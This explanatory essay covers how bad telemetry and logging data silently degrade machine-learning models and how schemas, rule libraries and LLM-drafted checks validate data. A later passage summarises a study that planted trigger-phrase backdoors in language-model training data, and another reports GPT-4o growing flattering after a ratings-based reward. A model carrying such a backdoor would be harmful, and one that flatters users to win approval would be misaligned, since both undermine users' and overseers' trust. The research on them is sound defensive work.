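Sometimes a fault affects only a slice of the data, such as the servers with a new driver. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a driver update on 2% of servers cuts its accuracy there to 50%. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.1%, which could easily be normal variation. Shankar and colleagues' example of a drop that matters is a 5% fall below the average of the previous seven days. The update would have to reach about 11% of the servers to cause a drop that large.

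Faults often concentrate in slices of the data. In 398 public census tables, Zhu and colleagues tried to predict from the other columns which values would be missing. Their predictions were very accurate for 91% of the columns with gaps, which suggests that most of the gaps were systematic. Census tables aren't telemetry, but the missing data from Chattanooga's oldest buses followed a similar pattern.

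Calculating accuracy separately for each driver version would reveal the damaged 2%. But someone has to think of that split in advance, and the pipeline has to record the driver version. Accuracy is also noisy on small slices, so a team that monitors hundreds of them will see it drop in some by chance.

An average can also hide the failure of an entire model when the outcome is rare. Suppose 980 of 1,000 servers answer in 5 ms and the other 20 in 250 ms. If the overload model's probabilities are correct, about 51 of the fast servers and 18 of the slow ones are overloaded. A model that raises an alert whenever the probability exceeds 50% flags the 20 slow servers and classifies about 947 of the 1,000 correctly.

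After its only input switches to seconds, the model returns about 5% for every server and flags none. It misses all 69 overloaded servers but is still right about the other 931, so accuracy falls only from 94.7% to 93.1% even though the input has become useless.

Calibration doesn't reveal the failure either. The model gives each server a 5% chance of overload and the true rate is 7%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is only about 0.02. Ovadia and colleagues warn that a model that returns the overall rate for every record is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one record from another.

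### When a broken feature costs nothing

Accuracy may also barely change because the fault does little harm. Meta's models can have tens of thousands of features, many of them highly correlated, so when one breaks, others often carry much the same information. According to Shankar and colleagues, accuracy usually stays the same if an unimportant feature becomes empty or fills with garbage. With so many features, some are almost always broken, and a team that blocked retraining for every fault would soon be running an out-of-date model. The researchers therefore count a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse.

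The same number of bad records can do very different amounts of harm. Zhu and colleagues compared patterns of missing training values in a diabetes dataset. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.95 on clean data. When 30% of records were affected, it fell to 0.87 with patterns that earlier researchers had designed by hand, and to 0.36 with the most damaging pattern that Zhu and colleagues' search found.

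A feature's importance can also depend on how it breaks. Suppose the overload model has a second input, disk temperature, with a weight of 0.0001. At 50 degrees, it adds only 0.005 to the score. If the sensor fails and returns 0, a server with a 27% probability of overload stays at 27%. If a driver update starts reporting thousandths of a degree, the same temperature arrives as 50,000 and adds 5 to the score, which raises the probability to 98%.

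## How bad records change what a model learns

A bad record given to a fixed model spoils one prediction. If the model also learns from the record, the error enters its parameters and affects later predictions, including those made from good data. How large the effect is and how long it lasts depend on the learning rule.

### One misread reward

After every trial, Q-learning revises SmartOverclock's estimate of the value of the action it took:

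new value = old value + α × error

The error is the target minus the old value, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. In full Q-learning, the target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the best value available in the next state. Without future rewards, the target is just the reward, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the true reward for running at 2.3 GHz is always 1. The estimate has settled at 1 when a fault turns one reward into 1,000. The error is 999, and the rule adds a tenth of it to the estimate, which jumps to 100.9. Each clean reading then removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 22 clean updates, the estimate is still about 10.8, and it takes 66 clean updates in total to return to within 10% of the true value.

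If 5% of readings are bad, one arrives about every 20 updates, so the estimate never settles. The last 66 readings are all clean only about 3% of the time. The estimate averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 50.95, with a standard deviation of about 50. The true values of the three frequencies may differ by only a few tenths, in which case the agent's choice depends more on which frequency happened to receive bad readings than on how well the workload ran.

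A lower learning rate doesn't remove this bias. With α at 0.01, one bad reading raises the estimate only to 10.99, but recovery takes 459 clean updates, and with 5% bad readings the estimate still averages 50.95. The agent also adapts more slowly when a customer starts a new job. A plain average of all readings recovers even more slowly. It would take 9,990 readings to dilute a single reading of 1,000 enough to bring the average within 10% of the true value.

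The direction of the error also matters. If a frequency's estimate is too high, the agent keeps choosing that frequency, and each trial lowers the estimate. SmartOverclock makes one update a second, so 66 updates take just over a minute if the workload stays in the same state.

If the estimate is too low, the agent avoids the frequency and learns about it only from random trials. These make up 10% of its decisions and are spread over three frequencies, so each frequency gets one about every 30 seconds. For example, if stopped counters return a reward of 0 for a frequency worth 1, and the next best is worth 0.95, the estimate falls to 0.9 and the agent switches. Raising the estimate back above 0.95 then takes seven good readings, or about three and a half minutes. An error of 1 that lowers the estimate can therefore distort the agent's choices for longer than an error of 999 that raises it.

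When the training target includes future rewards, the damage also spreads between states, because the value of each state is part of the target for every state that leads to it.

### One misread feature

A wrong feature can do similar damage even if the outcome is correct. Take the overload model from earlier, with its weight of 0.02 per millisecond of latency, and suppose it now learns online by gradient descent. After each record, the weight changes by

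learning rate × (outcome − predicted probability) × latency

where the outcome is 1 for an overloaded server and 0 otherwise. A learning rate of one millionth is reasonable for latencies in the hundreds. A healthy server that takes 100 ms has a predicted probability of 27%, so its record lowers the weight by 0.000027.

If the same record arrives in microseconds, its latency value is 100,000 and the model predicts a 100% probability of overload. This one record lowers the weight by 0.1, from 0.02 to −0.08. The model then gives slow servers a lower probability of overload than fast ones, and a server that takes 300 ms gets practically 0%.

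Good data reverse this drop in the weight only slowly. Only records from overloaded servers raise the weight, and each one with a latency of 300 ms raises it by at most 0.0003. The model would have to train on at least 300 of these records before it again gave a server with that latency a 50% probability of overload. Methods that limit how much one record can change the weight prevent changes this large.

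### Injected readings in SmartOverclock

Wang and colleagues fed the real SmartOverclock agent out-of-range IPS readings at random, for a fixed percentage of the time, while it managed the workload that alternates between computation and idling. With 5% bad readings and no checks, performance was 17% lower than with only valid data. When a range check discarded the bad readings, performance was as good as with valid data.

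A 17% loss is large for this agent. A rough estimate assumes that the workload's speed is proportional to processor frequency, which would make a fixed 2.3 GHz 53% faster than the nominal 1.5 GHz. The fixed frequency was 13% faster than SmartOverclock, so the agent would normally gain about 36% over the nominal speed. A 17% loss would shrink that gain to about 13%, so one bad reading in 20 would remove nearly two-thirds of the benefit of overclocking.

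The experiment used one server and one synthetic workload, and it injected only readings that a range check is certain to catch. It is good evidence that a small share of bad readings can do serious harm, but weak evidence that range checks prevent such harm in practice, since many real faults stay within the range. Suppose a workload that retires 1 billion instructions per second (IPS) has a reading of 9.2 billion, the maximum for the processor described earlier. A range check would accept that reading, but if the reward is proportional to IPS and α is 0.1, the estimate would rise from 1 to 1.82 and need 20 clean updates to recover.

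The random timing also made the errors less harmful than many real faults. A stopped counter or a misconfigured driver affects every reading until somebody fixes it, leaving no clean readings in between to correct the estimate.

SmartHarvest, the agent that lends out idle cores, can be misled by values within the range, because its counts from periods of full use are accurate but can understate demand. Wang and colleagues found that learning from those periods raised 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, by as much as 40% in image recognition and translation workloads. When the agent discarded those periods, the increase was well below 10%.

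### Faulty logs at MSN

On a news site, the record of a decision can be wrong even if every click is recorded correctly. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chooses stories for the MSN homepage. The system treats the task as a contextual bandit problem, in which a system observes a context, takes an action and learns the reward for that action only. The context includes the user's location and, for logged-in users, their age and past interests. The action is the choice of story for the most prominent slot, and the reward is a click.

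The system never finds out whether the user would have clicked on another story. It therefore makes some choices at random and logs the probability p of each choice. These logs let it estimate how a new policy, or rule for choosing stories, would have performed:

estimated reward = average of (reward ÷ p if the new policy agrees with the logged choice, otherwise 0)

Dividing by p, the probability that the system would show a story, corrects for how rarely some stories appear. A click on a story that had a 1% chance of being shown counts as 100 clicks. The estimate is correct on average if the log contains the true action and the true probability.

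Agarwal and colleagues tested the effects of four logging faults that they had met in practice. They split a day's MSN records into 80% for training and 20% for testing, introduced a fault and trained a policy. They compared the policy's estimated performance on the training data with its performance on the test data. With correct logs, the two figures were always within 5% of each other.

| Fault | How the researchers simulated it | Discrepancy between training and test |
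|---|---|---|
| Incorrect probability | Overrode the chosen story in 10% of training records | 3.0 times |
| Decision used as a feature | Added a feature equal to 1 for the chosen story and 0 for the others | 8.7 times |
| Modified feature | Replaced browsing history with default values in 20% of training records | 1.2 times |
| Deleted feature | Removed users' demographic features | 2.4 times |

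These factors measure how misleading the training estimate was, so a factor of 3 doesn't mean MSN would have lost two-thirds of its clicks. The researchers also chose how many records to alter, so ranking the faults by severity is risky.

The first fault occurs when editors lock a breaking story into the top slot. The log then pairs the editors' story with the probability of the story the system had picked. MSN's system chose at random in 33% of decisions, so with 33 stories available, each had a 1% chance of a random pick. If the system picked a story that had only this 1% chance and the editors replaced it, a click on the breaking story would count as 100 clicks, even though that story was certain to appear.

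In the second fault, the extra feature contains information that exists only after the decision. A policy can learn to pick whichever story has a 1 in that feature, so its choices match every record in the log. No record then counts as zero, and the estimate becomes the average of reward ÷ p over the whole log. In expectation, that equals the sum of the click rates of all the available stories. With ten stories that each attract clicks from 5% of viewers, the estimate would be 50%, but no policy could get more than 5%. This may be why the discrepancy was largest for this fault.

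Agarwal and colleagues also tested a timing fault in which every value was correct. They moved the clicks on the two most popular stories ahead of the other records, as if news of those clicks had arrived sooner. Because the model learned online, it partly forgot those stories as it processed later records, and the training estimate was 1.3 times the test result. With a constant learning rate, which gives recent records more weight, the factor rose to 1.7. A high learning rate helps a model adapt to new stories but makes the order of the records matter more.

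### Predictions that become training data

In all these examples, the fault came from outside the model. When a pipeline retrains on records it has logged, a fault can also pass from one model version to the next.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes this loop for the Google feature that got stuck at −1 for part of the traffic after a routine code change introduced a bug. The model kept making predictions, but they were less accurate for that traffic. The pipeline logged those records, matched them with outcomes and used them to train the next version. The training code accepted −1 because it is a valid integer. While the bug remained, each day's traffic added more bad records to the next day's training data.

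A model's choices can also affect the data it learns from. If a faulty record leads MSN's system to underrate a story, fewer users see it, so the log contains fewer clicks that could correct the mistake. SmartOverclock has the same problem when it wrongly avoids a frequency. In both systems, random choices slowly supply the missing evidence.

### Damage that outlasts the repair

Repairing the source stops new bad records but leaves the model unchanged. Shankar and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to fall a second time after the app's broken audio is repaired. The app is an imagined example, so they haven't measured that fall, but the reasoning is sound for any model that has had time to adapt to a fault.

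How long the damage lasts depends partly on how far back the training data go. Suppose a pipeline retrains every evening on the last seven days of data, and a fault lasts for three days. Nine consecutive models will then train on at least one bad day, six of them after the repair. The training data for all nine mix two versions of the same field. If the field switched from milliseconds to microseconds and back, no single weight suits both versions, and the model may learn one that is wrong for both. If the pipeline trains on its whole history, the bad days never drop out, though later data dilute them.

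One remedy is to restore a model from before the fault. At Meta, on-call engineers investigate whether a model in production is broken and should be replaced with an earlier version. The earlier version may also be inaccurate, because models go stale, sometimes quickly. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updates. It got 73% as many clicks as a policy trained on the second day's data, and 46% as many as one trained on the third day's. News changes unusually fast, so a model of server load would probably stay accurate for longer.

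Retraining on clean data avoids this choice, but only if the team knows when the fault began and which records it affected. When a failure is silent, the team is often unsure when it began. If the fault lasted five days and the team removes only three days of data, the replacement model will train on two days of bad data.

A new model can also inherit a problem if it starts from an old model's parameters. Agarwal and colleagues debugged an MSN model that performed poorly after starting from another model. The earlier model had trained on too narrow a range of data, which triggered a software bug that reset the limits on the new model's predictions to values incompatible with the real rewards. The new training data did not cause the problem. The researchers found such problems by replaying the online run exactly, using the system's records of its random choices, its models and the order in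 which it processed events.

### Unity and GPT-4o

Published estimates of the financial cost are rare, and those that exist are hard to attribute to bad data alone. In a well-known example from May 2022, Unity, which makes game development software and sells advertising, told investors that two problems in its advertising business would cost it about $110 million that year. A platform fault had reduced the accuracy of Audience Pinpointer, a tool that uses machine learning to choose which players see an ad. Some of Unity's training data had also lost their value, partly because the company had taken in bad data from a large customer. Since the $110 million covers both problems, the cost of the bad data is unknown.

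OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, also went wrong for several reasons. The model became noticeably more flattering and quicker to agree with users, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In its account, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, but it didn't say how much of the change in behavior the ratings caused.

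The ratings were also valid records, because users did press those buttons. But the assumption that a higher rating means a better answer failed, since people sometimes give high ratings to answers that merely agree with them. Checking the format and range of the ratings would not have revealed this problem. IPS has a similar weakness as a measure of performance when a program polls in a tight loop.

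### Whether the share or the number matters

In the Q-learning example, the harm depends on the contamination share ε, the fraction of bad records. If each bad record has a reward of 1,000 and the true value is 1, the estimate is too high by 999ε on average. One bad record in 10,000 makes it about 10% too high. Adding clean data helps, because doubling the number of good records while the number of bad ones stays the same roughly halves the average error.

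This doesn't hold for every kind of learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained large language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

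The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack was about equally effective against both.

Souly and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% while continuing to train an existing model. This time, the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching attack, but slowly and at different rates depending on how they had mixed in the poison.

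A likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean data, so another million clean documents contain no evidence about what should follow it. In the Q-learning example, by contrast, every good reading corrects the same estimate that the bad reading distorted. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

An accidental fault can create a similar pattern. If good records never contain −1, a model learns what −1 implies entirely from the bad ones. A decision tree that can create a leaf from as few as 20 records could create one for −1 from 20 bad records, even among a million good ones. If all 20 happened to come from overloaded servers, the tree could classify every server with a failed sensor as overloaded, and adding good records would not change that leaf.

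However, the figure of 250 is not a safety threshold for telemetry. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) that produce low-stakes behaviour. The attackers in the study also wrote every poisoned document to reinforce the same association. Accidental errors may not be consistent in this way, and 250 unrelated ones might have no measurable effect on a large model. Zhu and colleagues' diabetes experiment showed that the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

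Some accidents are both consistent and very large. A driver that leaves out kernel instructions distorts readings the same way on every server that uses it, until it is removed. At ten readings a second, SmartOverclock would collect 250 bad readings from one such server in 25 seconds.

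## Writing data assumptions down as checkable rules

Someone who knows what a counter measures can usually state some limits on its value, and a program can then test every reading against them. For SmartOverclock, Wang and colleagues require that

0 ≤ IPS ≤ maximum frequency × maximum instructions per cycle

The upper limit on instructions per second is the processor's clock speed multiplied by the most instructions it can retire in one cycle. The agent's top setting is 2.3 GHz, so assuming four instructions per cycle gives the ceiling of 9.2 billion mentioned earlier. The same ceiling holds for the average over a virtual machine's cores, because an average can't exceed its largest member. A correct ceiling never causes a false alarm, because even an unusual workload can't exceed it.

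The correct ceiling depends on the processor. One that can retire six instructions per cycle has a limit of 13.8 billion instructions per second at 2.3 GHz, so a rule with a fixed ceiling of 9.2 billion would reject accurate readings from the fastest workloads. A rule that looks up the instructions per cycle and maximum frequency for each processor type avoids this. It could also use the current frequency instead of the maximum. For a processor that retires four instructions per cycle, the ceiling at 1.5 GHz would then be 6 billion, which would exclude some wrong readings that the fixed rule lets through. A reading that spans a change of frequency would need the higher of the two limits.

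In the SOL framework, the developer puts such rules in a function called ValidateData. The framework runs it on every new data point and gives the point to the model only if it passes. Every agent must have this function, so a developer can't simply forget about bad data, although a function that accepts everything would also meet this requirement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that validating individual readings has limits.

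### Unit errors that stay within the range

If a driver update starts reporting instructions in thousands, a virtual machine that retires 1 billion instructions per second (IPS) will have a recorded IPS of 1 million. Even a workload running at the physical maximum would be recorded at only 9.2 million, far below the rule's ceiling. Every reading from the new driver therefore passes the rule, and the agent receives data showing an apparent 99.9% drop in performance.

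An error in the other direction is easy to catch. If the driver multiplied its counts by 1,000, any workload above 9.2 million IPS would break the rule, and a busy core normally retires far more than that. The rule misses division errors because dividing a count can't take it below the lower limit of 0. Raising that limit isn't a simple fix, because an idle virtual machine may really retire almost no instructions.

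Some quantities do have a useful lower limit. In *Deequ*, which presents Amazon's open-source library for checking data, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. One of its features is the trailer's length in seconds, which must be between 30 and 300. If someone switches the field to milliseconds, a one-minute trailer arrives as 60,000 and fails the check. A missing length filled in with 0 also fails.

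A range is certain to catch a change of unit if the conversion factor is larger than the upper limit divided by the lower one. For trailers this ratio is 10, so the rule would catch both milliseconds (a factor of 1,000) and minutes (a factor of 60). *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues), a checklist of tests for machine-learning systems at Google, suggests the rule that an adult's height is between one and ten feet. The ratio is again 10, but a metre is only 3.28 feet, so a six-foot person recorded as 1.8 after a switch to metres would pass. A switch to centimetres would produce 183 and fail. For IPS the lower limit is zero, so no conversion factor is large enough to guarantee detection.

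### Google's schema, field by field

A range covers one assumption about one field. The validation system that Zinkevich and colleagues describe collects such assumptions in a schema, a machine-readable list of the expected fields and the constraints on each. For each field, the schema can specify its type, how often it must be present, how many values it can hold and which values are allowed. The system computes statistics for each new batch of data and raises an alert when they conflict with the schema.

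The table applies these constraints to an imagined field that holds one IPS reading for each core of a four-core virtual machine.

| Constraint | Rule for the field | Fault that breaks the rule | Fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The values are integers | A parser returns the text "n/a" | The driver writes 0 after a failed read |
| Presence | At least 99% of records contain the field | An update renames the column | The collector fills gaps with the last known value |
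| Number of values | Each record has four values | A stopped core drops out of the list | A stopped core returns 0 |
| Domain | Each value is between 0 and 9.2 billion | The driver multiplies its counts by 1,000 | The driver reports in thousands |

Data type is the easiest constraint to check and also the easiest to evade. In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues explain that on-call engineers often have to restart a broken pipeline quickly. Declaring a numeric column as text stops the errors, because any value can be stored as text, but it leaves someone further down the pipeline to check the numbers. Some popular libraries then automatically convert text that looks numeric back into numbers. As an example of the large-scale damage automatic conversion can do, Biessmann and colleagues cite a finding that about a fifth of papers in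 leading genomics journals contained conversion errors introduced by Excel.

A presence rule sets the minimum share of records in which a feature must appear. It would catch the drop Zinkevich described, where a feature went from appearing in 90% of examples to 60%, provided the missing values are actually absent from the records. Biessmann and colleagues point out that measuring completeness is simple only if you know which symbol stands for a missing value. If a pipeline fills gaps with valid-looking defaults, the feature will appear to be present in 100% of records.

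A constraint on the number of values is useful for fields that hold a list, such as the readings from each core or the last ten pages a user visited. Code that averages the list will produce a number whether it receives four values or three, so without the constraint, the loss of a core may never cause an error.

The domain is the set of values that a feature may take. For a number this is usually a range, and for a category it is a list, such as the processor types in the fleet. Checking a category against its list catches misspelled or renamed values, but it misses an incorrect value that is on the list, such as when a server reports the processor type of a different server in the fleet.

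### Drafting and revising the schema

Writing these constraints from scratch is slow, so teams usually start with a draft that a program infers from existing data. If every latency in the training data is a number between 1 and 900, the program can propose a numeric type and perhaps a range. Breck and colleagues recommend computing statistics from the training data and then adjusting them using domain knowledge.

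They also suggest that it may help to reverse the order, writing down expectations before comparing them with the data. The reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose a failed timer has written −1 into some of the latency records. An engineer reviewing a long list of inferred limits may let the inferred minimum of −1 stand, but one who has already written "latency is positive" will notice the conflict and find the failed timer.

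After the engineers edit the draft schema, Google's teams keep it under version control alongside the source code. Colleagues review each change before it takes effect, and the history shows who made it and when. Much later, that history can help a team work out, for example, why a model started accepting empty fields in March.

The schema keeps changing because an alert can mean either that the data are wrong or that the schema is out of date. If the company buys servers with a new type of processor, the system raises an alert because the processor's name isn't on the permitted list, and an engineer should add it. If a feature gets stuck at −1, the engineer should instead repair the code that produces it. In both cases the system can propose a schema change that would stop the alert, and accepting it takes much less effort than investigating. A hurried engineer could therefore add a faulty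 value to the schema as a permitted one, and the system would never report it again. Reviewing schema changes as carefully as code partly protects against this.

### Testing training code with random data

A schema can also help find assumptions that nobody has written down. Google's system generates random records that satisfy the schema and runs the training code on them. If the code fails, it must depend on an assumption that isn't in the schema.

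Suppose the overload model takes the logarithm of latency, and the schema requires only that latency be a number. Real latencies are almost always positive, so the code may run for months without trouble. But if a program computes latency by subtracting one clock time from another, an adjustment to the clock can produce a negative result. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and many numerical libraries return a special value, NaN ("not a number"), instead of stopping. Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single update with this value turns the model's weight, and every later prediction, into NaN.

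Random data expose this problem almost immediately, because a generator given only the rule that latency is a number will soon produce a negative value. The team can then make the hidden assumption explicit, either by adding to the schema that latency must be positive, so that the system catches negative values before training, or by changing the code to handle them.

Breck and colleagues report that training on randomly generated input for a single step of gradient descent is enough to find many common mistakes in the use of machine-learning libraries. This test can't show whether the model learns anything useful, because random input contains no pattern to learn.

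It also requires code that engineers can run repeatedly without consequences. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026), a paper on generating data checks automatically, argues that this is often impractical in industry because many programs have side effects. For instance, a job that calculates discounts and emails them to customers can't be run on thousands of invented customers until someone builds a version that sends no email.

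### Google's figures on its own system

By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the system to check several petabytes of production data a day, according to Zinkevich and colleagues. The researchers examined more than 700 pipelines over 30 days to see which alerts fired and which problems engineers fixed. The most common alert was for a column in the data but not in the schema. Unexpected categories and missing columns came next, and engineers fixed more than half of the problems of each kind within the 30 days. Wrong data types were rare.

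These results suggest that engineers took the alerts seriously, which doesn't always happen with automatic warnings. They are weaker evidence of how many models the alerts protected, because a new column doesn't harm a model that doesn't read it, and an engineer can also stop an alert by loosening the schema.

The test with random data failed in 6% of more than 80,000 runs, or at least 4,800 times. Each failure meant either that the training code contained a hidden assumption or that the schema permitted data it should have excluded. There were probably far fewer distinct problems than failures, because one bug can cause many runs to fail before somebody fixes it.

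The best-known figure is a 2% increase in app installs from Google Play's main page. The system had found that some features were present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs, and installs rose after the team fixed this. This is a case of training-serving skew, a pipeline-caused difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The gain is evidence that data faults cost money. But the team found the fault by comparing two sets of data, so the figure is weaker evidence for the value of written limits on individual fields.

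All these figures come from the company that built the system, and none compares teams that used it with similar teams that did not. Google released the core of the system as an open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation. *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* (Mewald and Polyzotis, 2018) describes it as a tool for understanding, validating and monitoring data at scale.

Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google about the 28 tests on their checklist, which include capturing expectations in a schema. At most 80% of the teams had adopted any given test.

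### Hand-written constraints in Deequ

Amazon's Deequ lets engineers write tests for data much as programmers write tests for code, whereas Google's schema describes a dataset field by field. In the trailer example, the label that records whether a user clicked must be true or false, every record must have a film identifier and a genre, and the genre must be one that appeared in the training data. Another rule covers the whole batch and requires that the number of different films not exceed the number in the catalogue. Checking records individually could not detect a breach of this rule, because each invented identifier might look normal.

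Engineers can also supply their own test functions, such as one that compares the mix of genres with that in the training data. They can attach conditions to rules. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one column must be at least 99% complete in rows where another column is greater than ten. The agent could use a similar condition to solve part of the problem with IPS, requiring a minimum IPS only when the cores were busy, so that an idle machine would still pass.

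Deequ is designed for tables with billions of rows. It works out which statistics the rules need, such as the number of missing values or the largest value, and combines the calculations to read the data as few times as possible. If a rule fails, the pipeline can set the batch aside and notify an engineer.

A hand-written rule can contain knowledge that isn't in the data. For example, SmartHarvest has a rule against learning from periods when a customer uses every available core. The readings from those periods are accurate, so nothing in the readings themselves would lead a program to exclude them. But a person has to think of each rule, write it and keep it up to date.

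### Constraints learned from data

Deequ can reduce this work by proposing constraints from a profile of the data, a summary of each column's values. Other methods look for relations between columns. Biessmann and colleagues describe functional dependencies, in which the value in one column determines the value in another, as a postcode determines a city. Efficient methods can find these in large tables, but exact rules work poorly on noisy data because a single typing error breaks them. At the time of their review, none of these methods had been widely adopted in machine-learning pipelines.

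Learned constraints can be more specific than a type or a range. Auto-Validate, a Microsoft research system, learns patterns in text fields, such as the layout of a date. Conformance constraints are learned arithmetic relations that hold across several numeric fields.

Many telemetry fields are related in ways that a rule can check. For example, instructions per second (IPS) multiplied by cycles per instruction (CPI) gives cycles per second, which for a fully busy core should be close to its frequency. A core at 1.5 GHz might report an IPS of 1 billion and a CPI of 1.5, which multiply to 1.5 billion. If IPS alone switches to thousands, the product falls to 1.5 million and the check fails, even though IPS is still within its allowed range. But if the pipeline calculates both fields from the same faulty instruction count, IPS falls by a factor of 1,000 and CPI rises by the same factor, so the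 product doesn't change and the check misses the fault.

Another limitation of all learned constraints is that they describe the sample they came from. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel company that uses the rules Deequ proposes for its booking data without editing them. On the first night, a batch passes the rules even though a completed booking has no email address, and a program that emails discounts to customers with completed bookings crashes. Email addresses are often missing for other bookings, so the profile did not show that completed bookings needed them.

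On the second night, the rules reject a batch because it contains the location "GER" and a guest category of 3, which both turn out to be valid but rare. The engineers release the batch, and a model-training job then crashes because it divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero in this batch. The rules were too strict about harmless values and missed both of the conditions that mattered.

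The example is fictitious, but both errors follow from how the method works. A small sample won't contain every valid value, so tight limits around it cause false alarms, and loosening them lets more faults through. In telemetry, the zero standard deviation could easily come from a stuck sensor that returns the same reading all day.

### Rules drafted by language models

At the travel company, someone could have worked out the missing rules by reading the programs that used the data. The code that handled discounts looked up an email address for every completed booking, so each of those bookings needed one. The training code divided by a standard deviation, so that value could not be zero. The PrismaDV system uses large language models to read such code and draft the rules.

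PrismaDV starts by profiling a sample of the data. A language model then identifies the columns the program uses and the lines of code that handle them. From those lines it writes assumptions in plain language, such as "every completed booking has an email address", and turns each one into an executable rule. PrismaDV discards rules that contain errors or fail on the sample. It also links each rule to the assumption and lines of code behind it, so an engineer who receives an alert can see why the rule exists.

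*Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) summarises a test on five datasets, 60 programs and 125 batches with artificial errors. Each method predicted whether a batch would make a given program crash or produce a wrong result. Precision is the share of rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
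|---|---|---|
| Deequ, suggested rules | 65.8% | 14.4% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 65.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5, simple prompt | 80.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, coding agent | 78.6% | 20.3% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 70.5% | 86.6% |

The largest differences are in recall. Rules from a simple request to GPT-5 were usually right when they rejected data, but they missed over 90% of the harmful cases. PrismaDV caught almost 87% using the same model, which suggests that breaking the task into steps mattered more than the choice of model. About three in ten of PrismaDV's rejections were still false alarms.

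The comparison is less fair to the older tools than it looks, because it used Deequ's suggested rules unedited, and those are meant as a draft for an engineer to edit. It therefore doesn't measure how well good hand-written rules perform. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves, with help from language models, and injected artificial errors. But they had no obvious reason to make Deequ look bad, since one of them, Schelter, helped create it.

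A bigger limitation for machine learning is that much of what a model assumes isn't in its code. In the overload model, only the learned weight depends on the unit being milliseconds, so a language model reading the code couldn't infer the unit unless a variable name or comment mentioned it.

*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) describes a related system in which a language model writes "rule cards" before generating code. Some rules set a range, such as a discount between 0% and 90%. Others connect fields, such as requiring a return start date for any order marked as returned. A separate step resolves conflicts between the rules, because a model that drafts many rules can easily produce two that no record could satisfy together.

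People still have to correct the drafts. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system infers that a booking's status can take three values, when a fourth, "PENDING", is also valid. In PrismaDV, an engineer can correct the sentence that states the assumption, and the system rewrites the rule to match. Checking a sentence is easier than writing a rule, but the engineer has to know that bookings can be pending.

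### Agreements between teams

The person who knows what a field means often works on a different team from the person who depends on it. At Meta, the pipelines that produce features are separate from the models that use them, and Shankar and colleagues found that engineers are often responsible for features they didn't create. To address this, the producing team can agree to a data contract, which commits it to a schema and usually also to a definition of each field, a delivery schedule and a notice period before any change.

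For SmartOverclock, a contract with the team that maintains the driver might specify that the count covers retired instructions, including those executed by the kernel, that it is in single instructions rather than thousands, and that every core has a new reading every 100 milliseconds. The driver team could then check an update against the contract before releasing it, whereas checks at the model's end find a fault only after bad data have started to arrive, and somebody must then trace it to its source.

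Some of these promises are harder to test automatically than others. A program can easily confirm that there is a reading for every core. It is harder to confirm that the count includes kernel instructions, because the readings stay in range whether or not it does. For a promise like that, the contract is useful mainly because the driver's developers can learn from it that somebody depends on the current definition. They can then announce any change and give the new definition its own version number.

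One dataset may also have hundreds of consumers with different needs. In the travel company, the program that emailed discounts needed an address for every completed booking, but a daily report on active bookings did not. If the contract includes every consumer's requirements, the producing team will hold back data that most consumers could use. Chen and colleagues therefore argue for a separate set of rules for each program. These rules can be used with a contract that covers only what the producer can promise to everyone.

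Contracts work best inside one organisation. A research team that uses smartwatch data has little power to make the manufacturer announce changes to its algorithms. A contract also contains only the assumptions that somebody thought to include. Before Cloudflare's outage, it would have taken unusual foresight to write down that a query for a table's columns must return each column once.

### The burden of maintenance at Meta

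Before Shankar and colleagues began their work, Meta's infrastructure team had already built schema checks like Google's and constraints like Deequ's. The engineers responsible for each model had to list its features and set the limits, but they couldn't keep this up as the data changed and people moved to other teams.

The amount of work explains why. The two Instagram pipelines in the study each had at least 20,000 features. At five minutes per rule, writing one rule for each of 20,000 features would take one engineer about 1,670 hours, or most of a year. Some of the earliest rules would be out of date by then, and Meta has many pipelines.

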